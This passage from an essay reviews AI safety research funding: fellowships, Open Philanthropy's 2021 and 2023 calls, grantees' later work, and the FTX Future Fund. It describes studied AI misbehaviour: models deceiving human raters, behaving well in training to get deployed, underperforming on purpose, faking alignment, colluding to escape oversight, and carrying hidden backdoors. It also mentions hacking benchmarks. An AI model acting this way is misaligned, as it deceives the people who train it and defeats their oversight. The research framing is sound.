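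**Alex Tamkin**, also in the 2020 class, more plausibly changed topics after the award. He was studying how systems learn general-purpose representations of the world without labelled examples, a mainstream topic. In 2024, at Anthropic, he was the first author of the paper on Clio, a tool that summarizes large numbers of conversations so that staff can see how people use and misuse a chatbot without reading each chat. Possible reasons for the shift include the fellowship, the release of models good enough to have millions of users, and a job offer.

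Noam Brown (2018 class) mostly continued to make AI more capable. His program Libratus had beaten top poker professionals in January 2017, more than a year before the award. At Meta he worked on Cicero, which in 2022 played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level, and he later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Aidan Gomez (2019 class) had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. When he won the fellowship, he was trying to scale networks toward trillions of parameters. That same year he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models.

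Brown and Gomez had both made important contributions before they received their fellowships, and would very probably have continued without the money. A donor who worries about dangerous AI might see their awards as mistakes, but the fellowship shouldn't be blamed for Brown's work if it can't be credited with Hendrycks's.

### Separating selection from influence

Because Open Philanthropy chose students who already cared about AI's long-term effects, their later safety research can't show by itself that the money mattered.

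Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups differed from the start:

observed gap = effect of the fellowship + gap that would have existed anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 41 fellows and 30% of rejected applicants went on to work on safety, and that 25 of those 30 fellows would have done so without the award. The gap between the two groups is 43 percentage points (73% minus 30%). The fellowship changed what five of the 41 fellows did, which accounts for 12 points. The other 31 points arise because the judges chose applicants who were already more likely to work on safety.

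A better comparison would be between the lowest-ranked winners and the students ranked just below them. The two groups should be about equally talented and interested in safety, so a later difference between them would more plausibly come from the award. If both groups went on to do safety research equally often, the fellowship did little to change what students studied, though it may still have made the fellows' lives easier. If the students who just missed out more often moved into other work, the fellowship either drew students into safety research or kept them from leaving it.

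This program was too small for the method to work well. Taking the three students on either side of the line in each of the five years gives 15 winners and 15 near misses. If about half of each group ended up in safety, the 95% uncertainty in the difference would be about ±36 percentage points. Even matching every fellow to a near miss would leave it at ±22 points, so the study could easily miss a real effect of 12 points. It couldn't settle the question, but it would still be worth doing because it could rule out the boldest claims on either side.

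Researchers would also have to follow all the applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship, including those who left the field. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a report from the Research on Research Institute, describes data in which people whom a funder had first rejected had a higher citation impact when they applied again than people who had won the first time. This is probably because rejected people tend to reapply only if their research has gone well in the meantime, rather than because rejection helps scientists. A study of AI safety that counted only the rejected applicants still publishing in the field would have the same bias, and would make the fellowship look less useful than it was.

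RoRI also mentions that funders can choose among borderline applicants by lottery. This would give much cleaner evidence, because only chance would separate those who won funding from those who didn't. Open Philanthropy could have done this with, say, the last four places in each class, but with so few places it would have needed many years of results, or other funders willing to pool theirs.

A relatively cheap way to study the fellowships' effect is to ask the fellows what influenced them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who were doing or considering work on long-term risks, and asked what had led them to it. The survey was meant to show how people entered the wider community, and it had no comparison group of unsuccessful fellowship applicants. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and they may not want to tell a funder that its money made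 no difference. Still, a fellow who could name a project that the money allowed them to refuse would give better evidence than one who said the fellowship had been very helpful.

### The Howard Hughes study

The best evidence that funding people can change what they study comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes institute chose people and let them drop projects that weren't working. Its appointments generally lasted five years, with an easy first review and two years of reduced support for anyone it did not renew. A standard NIH grant typically lasted three to five years, paid for a project with defined results, and ended abruptly if reviewers turned down a renewal.

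A project grant doesn't always control what a scientist studies. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH for money for three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and put almost all of it into that project. It succeeded, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. But he thought his funding would have ended if he had failed to get good data in time, and most people would not take that risk.

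Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of unsuccessful nominees, so for comparison they used 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. After removing people with no close counterpart in the other group, they had 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners. Their preferred method had two steps. They first gave more weight to prize winners whose publications, funding and other characteristics made them look like the sort of person the Hughes institute would appoint. They then compared the changes in the two groups:

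effect = (Hughes after − Hughes before) − (weighted controls after − weighted controls before).

The second step removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as greater talent or ambition. By this estimate, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. The increase was 55% for papers in the most-cited 5% and about 97% for those in the top 1%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks and not simply getting better at everything.

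The result that matters most for the fellowship is about research topics, measured by the standard keywords that PubMed, the main index of medical research, gives to papers. After their appointments, the Hughes scientists reused their old keywords about 10% less than the comparison group did. Their keywords were also newer to science as a whole, and a wider range of journals cited their work. So long-term support with few conditions seemed to make scientists change what they studied, though modestly on this measure.

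Azoulay and colleagues could not fully rule out that the judges had picked people who may have branched out even without the appointment. Hughes scientists also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than the others. Because the money and the freedom came together, it is hard to tell which of them produced the results. The institute supported only exceptional scientists and gave them detailed feedback from leading experts, which would be difficult to provide to many more people.

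There are other reasons the result may not apply to PhD students. The Hughes investigators ran their own laboratories, whereas a student has an adviser. The two groups also published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, when a PhD fellowship is usually over.

The more basic difference is that Open Philanthropy wanted students to move into a particular field, AI safety, while the Hughes institute had no preferred topic for its scientists. Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists with more freedom moved away from their old topics. If freedom makes students more adventurous, some will move into safety and others into protein folding or a startup. A fellowship with no set topic can reliably lead students to safety only if it chooses those who already lean that way, and that again makes its influence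 hard to see.

The study's design is probably more useful here than its numbers. Researchers could compare the 41 fellows with students who won other prestigious machine learning fellowships in the same years, at the same universities, with similar earlier publications, and check whether the fellows' papers moved toward safety topics more than the other students' did. They wouldn't need Open Philanthropy's confidential rankings. This method would not detect an interest in safety that had yet to appear in print, the same weakness Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged, but it would still provide much better evidence than a list of successful alumni.

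### How the fellowship ended

The April 2022 class of fellows was the last. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which lists all the awards, has no later entries and doesn't explain why the program ended. The program had not lost applicants or money. Applications had more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, and 2022 was Open Philanthropy's biggest year for grants up to then.

The funder may have found broader programs more convenient. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reported that the part of the organization concerned with the long-term future had used open calls to find hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects. By comparison, reading nearly 400 applications to choose five people in an annual competition looks like a lot of work. Berger doesn't link the open calls to the fellowship competition, so this explanation is a guess.

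The Future of Life Institute's fellowship was the closest thing to a successor, and it had stricter terms. It was open to students who planned to work on existential safety and to existing PhD students who would not otherwise have funding for such work. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had welcomed students with other funding. The funding condition addresses the right question, whether students could do this work without the fellowship, although applicants have an obvious reason to say they could not. The institute last took PhD applications in November 2025. It skipped the fall 2026 round to reassess the program and has set no date for its return.

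## Did the 2021 request for proposals change what professors worked on?

Alongside the fellowships, Open Philanthropy gave money directly to professors it had chosen. In 2017, a year after it helped launch Stuart Russell's center, it recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang and three graduate students at Stanford. It hoped to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1,500,000 for Liang, and Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists $1,111,000 for Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley. Many of the other grants were for adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for work by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr at Stanford because it thought that studying worst-case performance could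 help ensure that models do the right thing in general. It recommended $1,430,000 for Aleksander Madry at MIT, and Good Ventures lists $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. Dawn Song, Zico Kolter, Dimitris Tsipras, Robin Jia and Cihang Xie received roughly $300,000 each, for a total of about $3.7 million including Madry's and Schmidt's grants. Madry, Song and Kolter were already leading researchers on robustness, so the money mostly supported the kind of work they already did.

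### The October 2021 call

In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy named the topics and let anyone apply. Asya Bergal, who ran the call with Nick Beckstead, posted it on the forum LessWrong on 28 October as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years for projects on deep learning. An earlier draft had set the limit at $750,000. Grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for a larger grant.

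Beckstead and Bergal opened with their own view of the risk, which they said might not represent the whole organization's. They found it plausible that later this century AI would do most productive work more cheaply than people, and they worried that very capable systems would acquire bad goals and seek power to pursue them. Companies and armies might deploy such systems anyway if safer ones cost more or took longer to build.

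They then described how training a system on human ratings could fail. People may rate actions wrongly when the consequences are too complex for them to judge. A system that understands its raters could exploit this by doing things that only look good. A system might also behave well in training and then, in unfamiliar conditions, keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, which they called competent misgeneralization. In the worst case, it would behave well in training so that people would deploy it.

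Beckstead and Bergal thought researchers would do better work if they understood these views. Applicants did not have to say they agreed, but their two-to-five-page proposals had to explain how success would help prevent one of these failures or otherwise make people less likely to lose control of the future. Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine this explanation critically, and told applicants to spend most of the proposal on the research plan and the hoped-for outcome.

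This requirement made relabeling existing work harder than in 2015, when reviewers rejected or advanced most applicants based on about a page of text. A professor with an existing project now had to work out a believable connection between it and a specific failure. But the requirement also favored applicants who already knew the arguments, and a well-argued connection doesn't show that the project is new.

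### What the four directions asked for

In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, Jacob Steinhardt wanted reproducible measurements of problems that might get worse as AI improves. Anecdotes, thought experiments, theorems and better training methods did not qualify. One of his suggestions was to train a model on ratings from rushed workers and check how often more careful people caught it misbehaving. Repeating this with stronger models would show whether slightly better supervision could keep up with much better models.

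Steinhardt also asked for measurements of "intent misalignment", where a model gives a bad answer although it understands the request and could give a better one. For example, a coding assistant might write correct code when the prompt contains a professional's code, but buggy code when it contains a beginner's. Both prompts ask for the same thing, so the correct answer shows that the model had the skill. Better results after extra training on the task would not show this, because the model might have learned the skill during that training.

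He was also interested in abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In earlier experiments, a fourfold increase in model size had raised a translation score from 5 to 25, while a 1,750-fold increase had raised accuracy on a test of physical common sense only from 65% to 85%. Forecasting such differences would give people more time to prepare.

Ajeya Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* is about how people can judge work they don't understand. If a company trained a powerful model to maximize profit, the model might learn to steal or falsify the accounts. Human raters could punish obvious theft, but they might approve financial contracts so complicated that nobody recognized them as theft. If they rejected everything they didn't understand, the model would be much less useful, and a competitor that trained its model on profit alone might win.

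Cotra suggested training helper models to point out flaws, or breaking a hard judgment into easier questions. She also suggested training a model on judgments people made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then testing whether it could match what they would conclude after five hours. She especially wanted experiments in which non-experts supervised models on tasks such as legal advice or programming.

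The interpretability direction was the most technically specific. In *Interpretability*, Chris Olah (2021) compared a neural network's parameters to the low-level instructions of a computer program. Testing can catch problems people anticipate, but programmers find many others by reading the code. Nobody could read a large neural network this way, so Olah asked researchers to work backward from the parameters to algorithms that people can understand. He preferred a rigorous account of a tiny part of a model to a loose account of all of it.

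The largest piece of a neural network that anyone had reverse-engineered had only about 50,000 parameters, and researchers understood only about 30% of the neurons in the best-understood image network. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. An auditor who found a "female" neuron that excited a "nurse" neuron and inhibited a "doctor" neuron would suspect bias, but if the first neuron also responded to wheels and trees, the connection's meaning would be much less clear. Olah thought that networks might store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, and he asked whether researchers could "unfold" such networks. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano agreed with the emphasis on small parts and said he would go slightly further.

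Owain Evans wrote the research direction on truthful and honest AI. By his definitions, a truthful system avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but untruthful. If it says the Earth is round to do better on a quiz, it is truthful but dishonest. This matters for alignment because a reliable system could report the consequences of its own actions, which people could consider when they rate it.

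It is hard to test a model's honesty where people can't check its answers, so Evans described a way to simulate that situation. Researchers would train a model to translate German, Spanish and French, teach it to answer questions honestly about German and Spanish, and then see whether it was honest about French. He also saw a conceptual problem. If a model can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no", it is unclear which answer the model itself believes.

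### Who received the money

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002. Good Ventures' list of the same title, updated in May 2025, also has 24 recipients but a total of $16,604,737. It omits the four people whom the first list named without an institution and adds four academics, Surya Ganguli, Yonatan Belinkov, Daniel Kang and David Krueger. Good Ventures gives no reason for the changes. It may have moved the individuals' awards elsewhere, so their absence doesn't mean they lost the money.

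All the recipients on the revised list worked at universities or similar academic institutes except Peter Clark, who worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Eight recipients worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two (David McAllester and Michael Wellman) on measuring and forecasting risks. Good Ventures lists Chelsea Finn under "other".

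These awards averaged about $690,000, compared with about $176,000 in 2015. That is about $345,000 a year over two years, close to what Open Philanthropy had given Liang annually for himself and three students. A professor could therefore set up a small team on a new subject, whereas most of the 2015 grants had been too small for that. Their weak point was their length, because a new PhD student would still need about three more years of funding when the grant ended.

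The popular directions were close to what language researchers already studied. Evans noted that truthfulness was related to existing work on "factuality", and several of the recipients had published on summarization, question answering or explanations. Steinhardt, however, had ruled out the new methods and theorems that machine learning professors mostly publish. He also favored studies of how a problem changes with model size, which require access to many models, some of them expensive to run. That may be why his direction had so few winners, but without application figures it is impossible to rule out that many people applied and the judges were strict.

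### What six recipients studied before and after

Comparing a professor's papers from before April 2022 with later ones is a rough test of whether the request changed their work. The six professors below had long publication records and together cover all four research directions, but they are not a random sample.

**David Bau** had been studying what individual units in image networks respond to since at least 2017. In 2020 he and his colleagues edited the rules inside an image generator. His best-known paper on language models, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), first appeared in February 2022, two months before the award. The paper acknowledges an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy that supported Bau, Meng and Belinkov, along with support from DARPA and Israeli funders.

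Their experiment looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", recorded its internal states, then ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it could no longer answer "Seattle" reliably. Then they restored one internal state at a time:

effect of a state = P(Seattle, with noise and that state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

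Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The team then edited a middle layer to change individual facts, and a follow-up paper extended the method to as many as 10,000 facts at once. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the tracing results hardly predicted which layer was best to edit, so the paper's tracing and editing results support each other less than they seem to. Still, many groups adopted the tracing method. Open Philanthropy gave Bau another $562,128 over two years, and NSF later committed $9 million to a shared facility he leads for studying how large models work internally. Bau was extending an existing research program, which he had already moved to language models before the award.

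**Samuel Bowman**'s research changed more. He was known for GLUE and SuperGLUE, general tests of language understanding. After the award, his group at New York University worked largely on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), which acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support, tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story they can't read. Judges heard either two people who had read the story argue for opposite answers, quoting from it, or a single "consultant" argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation. The debaters were mostly people, so the result is only indirect evidence about debates between AI systems.

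But Bowman had begun to change direction before he received the grant. In October 2021, the month of the call, he published a paper warning that researchers who understate what language models can do make it harder to prepare for the models' harms. In April 2022 his group reported that showing people a single argument for each possible answer to a question did not help them answer it, and that experiment must have started before the award. The grant may have let him do much more of this work. He went to Anthropic on sabbatical in 2022 and stayed there.

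**Roger Grosse** at Toronto had worked mainly on faster training and on estimating uncertainty. His most relevant later paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), asks which training examples most affected a model's answer. If f is a measure of how likely the answer is, and L is the model's error on a training example z, the influence of giving z more weight is approximately

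−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ is the model's parameters and H describes how the total training error curves around them. For a model with billions of parameters, nobody can compute H directly. Grosse had helped develop a good approximation to similar matrices in 2015 to speed up training, and a version of it made the method work on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential examples tended to share ideas with the answer, whereas in smaller ones they often just shared words.

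Grosse applied older methods to a new question. But he did this work with Anthropic, where he had joined the alignment researchers while keeping his post at Toronto, and the company had models that his university did not. This makes it hard to tell how much the grant contributed.

**Greg Durrett** at Texas mostly extended his existing work. In 2020 his group was checking whether automatic summaries matched their sources, and it later studied fact-checking and the unreliable explanations that language models give for their answers. But his group's *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) examined training on human ratings directly. It found that much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of it. This is close to what Cotra had asked about and would have been an odd subject for a group interested only in summaries.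 The grant may have added a useful project without redirecting the whole laboratory.

**Michael Wellman** at Michigan shows little sign of having changed topic. He had a grant from the 2015 competition to study trading programs. In 2020 he and Xintong Wang published a study of programs that learn to manipulate markets while avoiding detection, and in 2023 he co-wrote one about a program that learns to manipulate a financial benchmark. Trading is a sensible place to measure how AI exploits a badly designed target, but he was working on it before the 2021 request.

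**Dylan Hadfield-Menell** kept working on alignment, but the systems he studied and his methods changed. As a student, he developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. By 2023, he was at MIT studying language models. He and colleagues investigated why a model's answers sometimes disagree with what its internal states suggest is true, which fits Evans's direction closely. They also collected 20,000 statements that people had labelled as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither, and used them to provoke false claims from a model.

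Bowman and Grosse made the clearest moves into alignment, and both ended up at the same company. This may be a success for a funder that mainly wants the research done, but it is less good for building the field inside universities, because students get less time with an adviser who has left or has two jobs.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the money. ChatGPT came out seven months after the awards, and language researchers began to study large models and human feedback whether or not they had a grant. As with the fellowships, the rejected applicants would be the natural comparison, but Open Philanthropy has not published their names. Economists have found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics, so it is more plausible that these grants led some researchers to do so than that the 2015 grants did.

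One of the most influential results on honesty shows how difficult it is to credit a single program. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, 2022) looks for a model's beliefs without asking it anything and without using correct answers. The idea is that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If p⁺ is the estimated probability that a statement is true and p⁻ the probability for its negation, the method searches the model's internal states for a direction that minimizes

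[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the useless solution of giving everything a probability of one half. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Researchers at DeepMind later proved that many features other than truth satisfy the same conditions, so the method may instead find, for example, what a character in the text believes. Dan Klein had a 2022 award, Collin Burns was a 2021 fellow, and Steinhardt had a direct grant and had written one of the four directions. Open Philanthropy clearly had some part in the paper, but probably not only through the request for proposals.

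### The 2023 calls

The subject that had the fewest winners in 2022 became the main one a year later. On 10 November 2023, Cotra (2023) announced two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks that test AI agents and one for research on the real-world effects of language models. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running code or using a web browser.

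Open Philanthropy expected to give between $300,000 and $3 million per benchmark project, over six months to two years. It wanted tasks that resembled real professional work, with the hardest taking a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improved, so that people would have some warning. It excluded tests of fairness, values, and resistance to users who try to get around a model's safeguards.

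Applicants no longer had to connect their work to a theory of misaligned AI. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would persuade skeptics if agents did well and reassure worried experts if agents did badly. The winners included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor well known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, which suggests that the funder didn't support only people who shared its view of the risk.

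It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. The 12 awards below come to about $14.5 million.

| Lead or organization | What the benchmark tests | Award | Listed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Cybersecurity | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
| Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He, New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| Yizheng Chen, Maryland | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | Good Ventures |
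| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and doing research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
| Karthik Narasimhan, Princeton | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Good Ventures |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto, Stanford | Ideas for machine learning research | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Arvind Narayanan, Princeton | AI research | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
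| Daniel Kang, Illinois | Hacking | $800,000 | Good Ventures |
| Koushik Sen, Berkeley | Software engineering | $739,866 | Good Ventures |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, Cambridge | Data science | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| Florian Tramèr, ETH Zürich | Attacks on published defenses | $130,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Four of the 12 awards, worth $7.5 million, were for cybersecurity and hacking. Six went to people or groups that Open Philanthropy had supported before: Liang, He, Hashimoto, Kang, Tramèr and the Algorithmic Research Group. Some of them changed subject over the years. Kang, for instance, had become known for systems that search large amounts of video quickly, and by early 2024 he was testing whether language models could break into websites. But a funder that returns to people it knows can easily fill a call for proposals, even if few new researchers enter the field.

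Others were already doing this kind of work when the call opened. Narasimhan's group had published SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems, the month before.

Cybench is probably the most widely used of the funded benchmarks. Stanford Law School's *AI Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins Cybersecurity Prize* credits it to a team led by the law student Andy Zhang, with guidance from Liang, Boneh and the law professor Daniel Ho. The benchmark contains 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, each labelled with the fastest human team's time. In 2024 the best agents, working without hints, could solve only tasks that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken almost 25 hours.

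Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that government testers in Britain and the United States soon used Cybench to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They also used LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills that the same call supported. By early 2025, a model had matched or beaten people in two of the five LAB-Bench categories the report considered.

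Cybench was still in use in 2026, but it had become too easy. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the benchmark's tasks when allowed 30 attempts at each. Researchers can still use a benchmark like this to check that a model has reached a certain level, but no longer to compare the strongest models. Open Philanthropy had wanted scores to rise gradually but had said it was unsure how to achieve this, and it proved very hard to do.

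GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from Bowman's group, had a similar history. The group designed it in 2023 to study supervision, as part of its work on human feedback, and chose questions that skilled non-experts answered correctly only 34% of the time, even with half an hour and internet access. AI companies instead adopted it as a standard benchmark of ability, a use its designers had considered secondary. Coefficient Giving cites a rise in AI scores from 56% to 87.7% on its hardest part, where human experts scored 69.7%.

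Hashimoto's project has probably stayed relevant longer, because stronger models don't make its question obsolete. In 2024 his group asked over 100 language researchers to write research ideas or to review ideas without knowing which came from an AI. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Scores for the AI's ideas then fell much more than scores for the human ones, and the early advantage disappeared. Stopping after the first reviews would have led the group to the wrong conclusion about how useful the ideas were.

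Open Philanthropy had considered the serious objection that good tests of dangerous abilities give developers a target and may speed up progress, but it decided that the benefits of the benchmark call were greater. Cybersecurity and software scores did become common in product announcements, although companies had strong commercial reasons to improve these skills even without the benchmarks.

The call on real-world effects was much smaller. In *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, Open Philanthropy invited experiments on productivity, surveys of users, interviews with companies and forecasts by experts, but warned that it was more likely to turn down these proposals. It closed the call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants. More than half of that probably went to a panel of experts who forecast AI progress, for which Open Philanthropy recommended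 $1,071,000.

### Which topics were still on the list in 2025

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a much larger call for technical research, with about $40 million available. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes 21 research areas and marks the ones the funder favored most. Comparing them with the four directions in the 2021 request shows which interests the funder kept.

Interpretability did best, with seven of the 21 areas concerning ways to make models more transparent, from finding how networks represent features to monitoring their internal states during use. The emphasis had moved from understanding a whole network toward methods that catch specific problems. Olah's question about unfolding neurons had a partial answer by then. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and an independent group each trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed signals into features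 that people could often name. Work on the question continued after the 2021 call, but much of the progress came from a company that Olah had co-founded and from people outside the list of professors.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy still sought research on measuring risks, through two calls for proposals. Several research areas listed in one call involved experiments on bad behavior that Beckstead and Bergal could only describe as a possibility, including models that pretend to be aligned during training. The other call covered tests of dangerous abilities.

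Human feedback became a smaller topic. Researchers could still apply to study how models exploit their human overseers. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in debate, but now as part of testing whether misaligned systems could work together to escape oversight. By then, AI companies were funding much of the research themselves. Truthful and honest AI, the direction with the most recipients in 2022, no longer had its own heading. Parts of it continued in work on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and on detecting deception from the model's internal states.

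Adversarial machine learning was not among the four directions in 2021, even though Open Philanthropy had just spent millions on robustness. It came first in the 2025 list, with five areas. Three of its topics were among the funder's favorites: inputs that make agents pursue goals their developers tried to prevent, tests of systems for controlling AI, and experiments that hide a bad behavior in a model to see whether safety training removes it. Few of the professors who received the earlier robustness grants were working on agents at the time. They mostly studied how small changes to a picture could fool an image classifier.

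## What the FTX Future Fund paid for, and what its collapse cost

The FTX Future Fund became the field's second large donor when it opened in late February 2022, while Open Philanthropy was still choosing the winners of its 2021 request for proposals. The fund's money came mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, and it planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, had run Open Philanthropy's request with Asya Bergal months before.

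### Three ways of giving money away

The FTX Future Fund's launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund*, invited anyone with a suitable project to apply by 21 March. More than 1,700 people and groups applied in three weeks. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that a first reviewer scored each application out of 10. About 340 scored 6 or more, and the fund funded 18% of those. More than half scored below 4, and hardly any of them received money. The open call produced 69 grants, and most applicants heard back within about two weeks.

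The second channel was regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people private budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them recommend grants to anyone they thought deserved one. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and typically approved it within 72 hours. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget.

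Staff also made 25 grants of their own, using more than half of the money. They had expected other funders to pay for most of the best projects in this group anyway, and as of June they still thought so.

| Channel | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total | AI share of the money | Average AI grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million | 19% | $330,000 |
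| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million | 35% | $180,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million | 7% | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million | 15% | $260,000 |

The columns don't add up exactly because the fund rounded its totals. It also gave the open call's total as $26 million. AI received less than either the effective altruism community ($34 million) or protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). One nonprofit, Ought, received $5 million of the $11 million in AI regrants for a research assistant based on a language model, which makes the regranting average misleading. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000.

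### The case for speed, and the case against it

The best argument for deciding quickly is that career choices have deadlines. The FTX Future Fund gave the example of Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student whose paper on biological weapons impressed a regrantor. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity. An expert panel like the one in 2015, which took four months from first proposals to awards, would have decided too late.

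Regrantors also knew people the staff didn't, and the staff thought they would not have heard about most of the regrants otherwise. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, without deferring to the regrantor. They might not have made the rest, worth about $6 million, on their own judgment. They made this estimate only a few months after the first grants.

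The 72-hour check did not include an expert opinion on the research. A regrantor who was a good judge of people could make up for that, but if a regrantor misjudged a technical proposal, nobody else would catch the mistake. The fund paid regrantors partly by the volume and quality of their grants, and partly by whether it later chose to fund the same projects itself. It hoped regranting would find opportunities its staff had overlooked, but the second part of the payment rewarded regrantors for guessing what the staff would like.

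The fund also didn't publish the regrantors' names. Several people who commented on the June update defended this, arguing that a public list would bring too many requests and make regrantors doubt their friends' motives. One of them admitted that secrecy risked nepotism. The fund had no further open call planned, so a professor who didn't know a regrantor had no obvious way to apply after 21 March.

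The open call was meant to reach outsiders, and the staff were disappointed with it. Most of the applications they liked came from people already working in their areas or from the effective altruism community, and many others seemed "relatively shoehorned" into the fund's interests. This is the relabelling worry again, from a funder with 1,700 applications. But one commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to work out a new project, and another hadn't heard of the fund until mid-April. I think the result reflects the short deadline more than the number of outsiders willing to change fields.

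A large first round can still include expert review. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals before AISI chose 60.

### What the fund promised to universities

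*FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public lists from July 2022, has 112 entries, so it leaves out many of the smaller regrants. The lists show how much FTX promised, not how much it had paid. Seven entries are for AI safety research by named people at universities.

| Researcher | Project | FTX promise | Later Open Philanthropy grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | Alignment theory in the mathematics department | $1,500,000 | $342,645 |
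| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | Learning human values that still apply in new situations | $800,000 | Unclear |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | Whether language models combined with reinforcement learning could deceive and persuade people | $600,000 | Unclear |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | Models that point out flaws in other models' arguments | $380,000 | Unclear |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers | Statistical arguments about existential risk, AI risk and policy | $380,000 | Unclear |
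| Daniel Brown, Utah | Checking whether a system's values match a person's | $280,000 | $140,000 |
| Claudia Shi, Columbia | Research assistants for a PhD student in AI safety | $100,000 | Unclear |

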